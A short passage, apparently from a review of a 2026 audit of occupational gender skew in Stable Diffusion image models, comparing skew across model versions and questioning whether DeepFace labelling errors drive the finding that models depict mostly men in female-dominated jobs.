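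Independent data from Wu, Shen and colleagues also show SDXL as more skewed than its two predecessors. Across the ten jobs they tested, the average distance from parity was 41.7 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 45.6 for version 2.1 and 49.0 for SDXL. The evidence comparing SDXL with Stable Diffusion 3 Medium comes only from the 2026 audit, which used SDXL images generated at an unsuitable size.

The paper's most surprising result is that the models show mostly men in jobs held mostly by women. This is also the result that DeepFace's known weakness could most easily produce, so it should not be accepted without better labels. Labelling the 400 images of nurses by hand would take an afternoon and would show how much of the result comes from DeepFace's errors.
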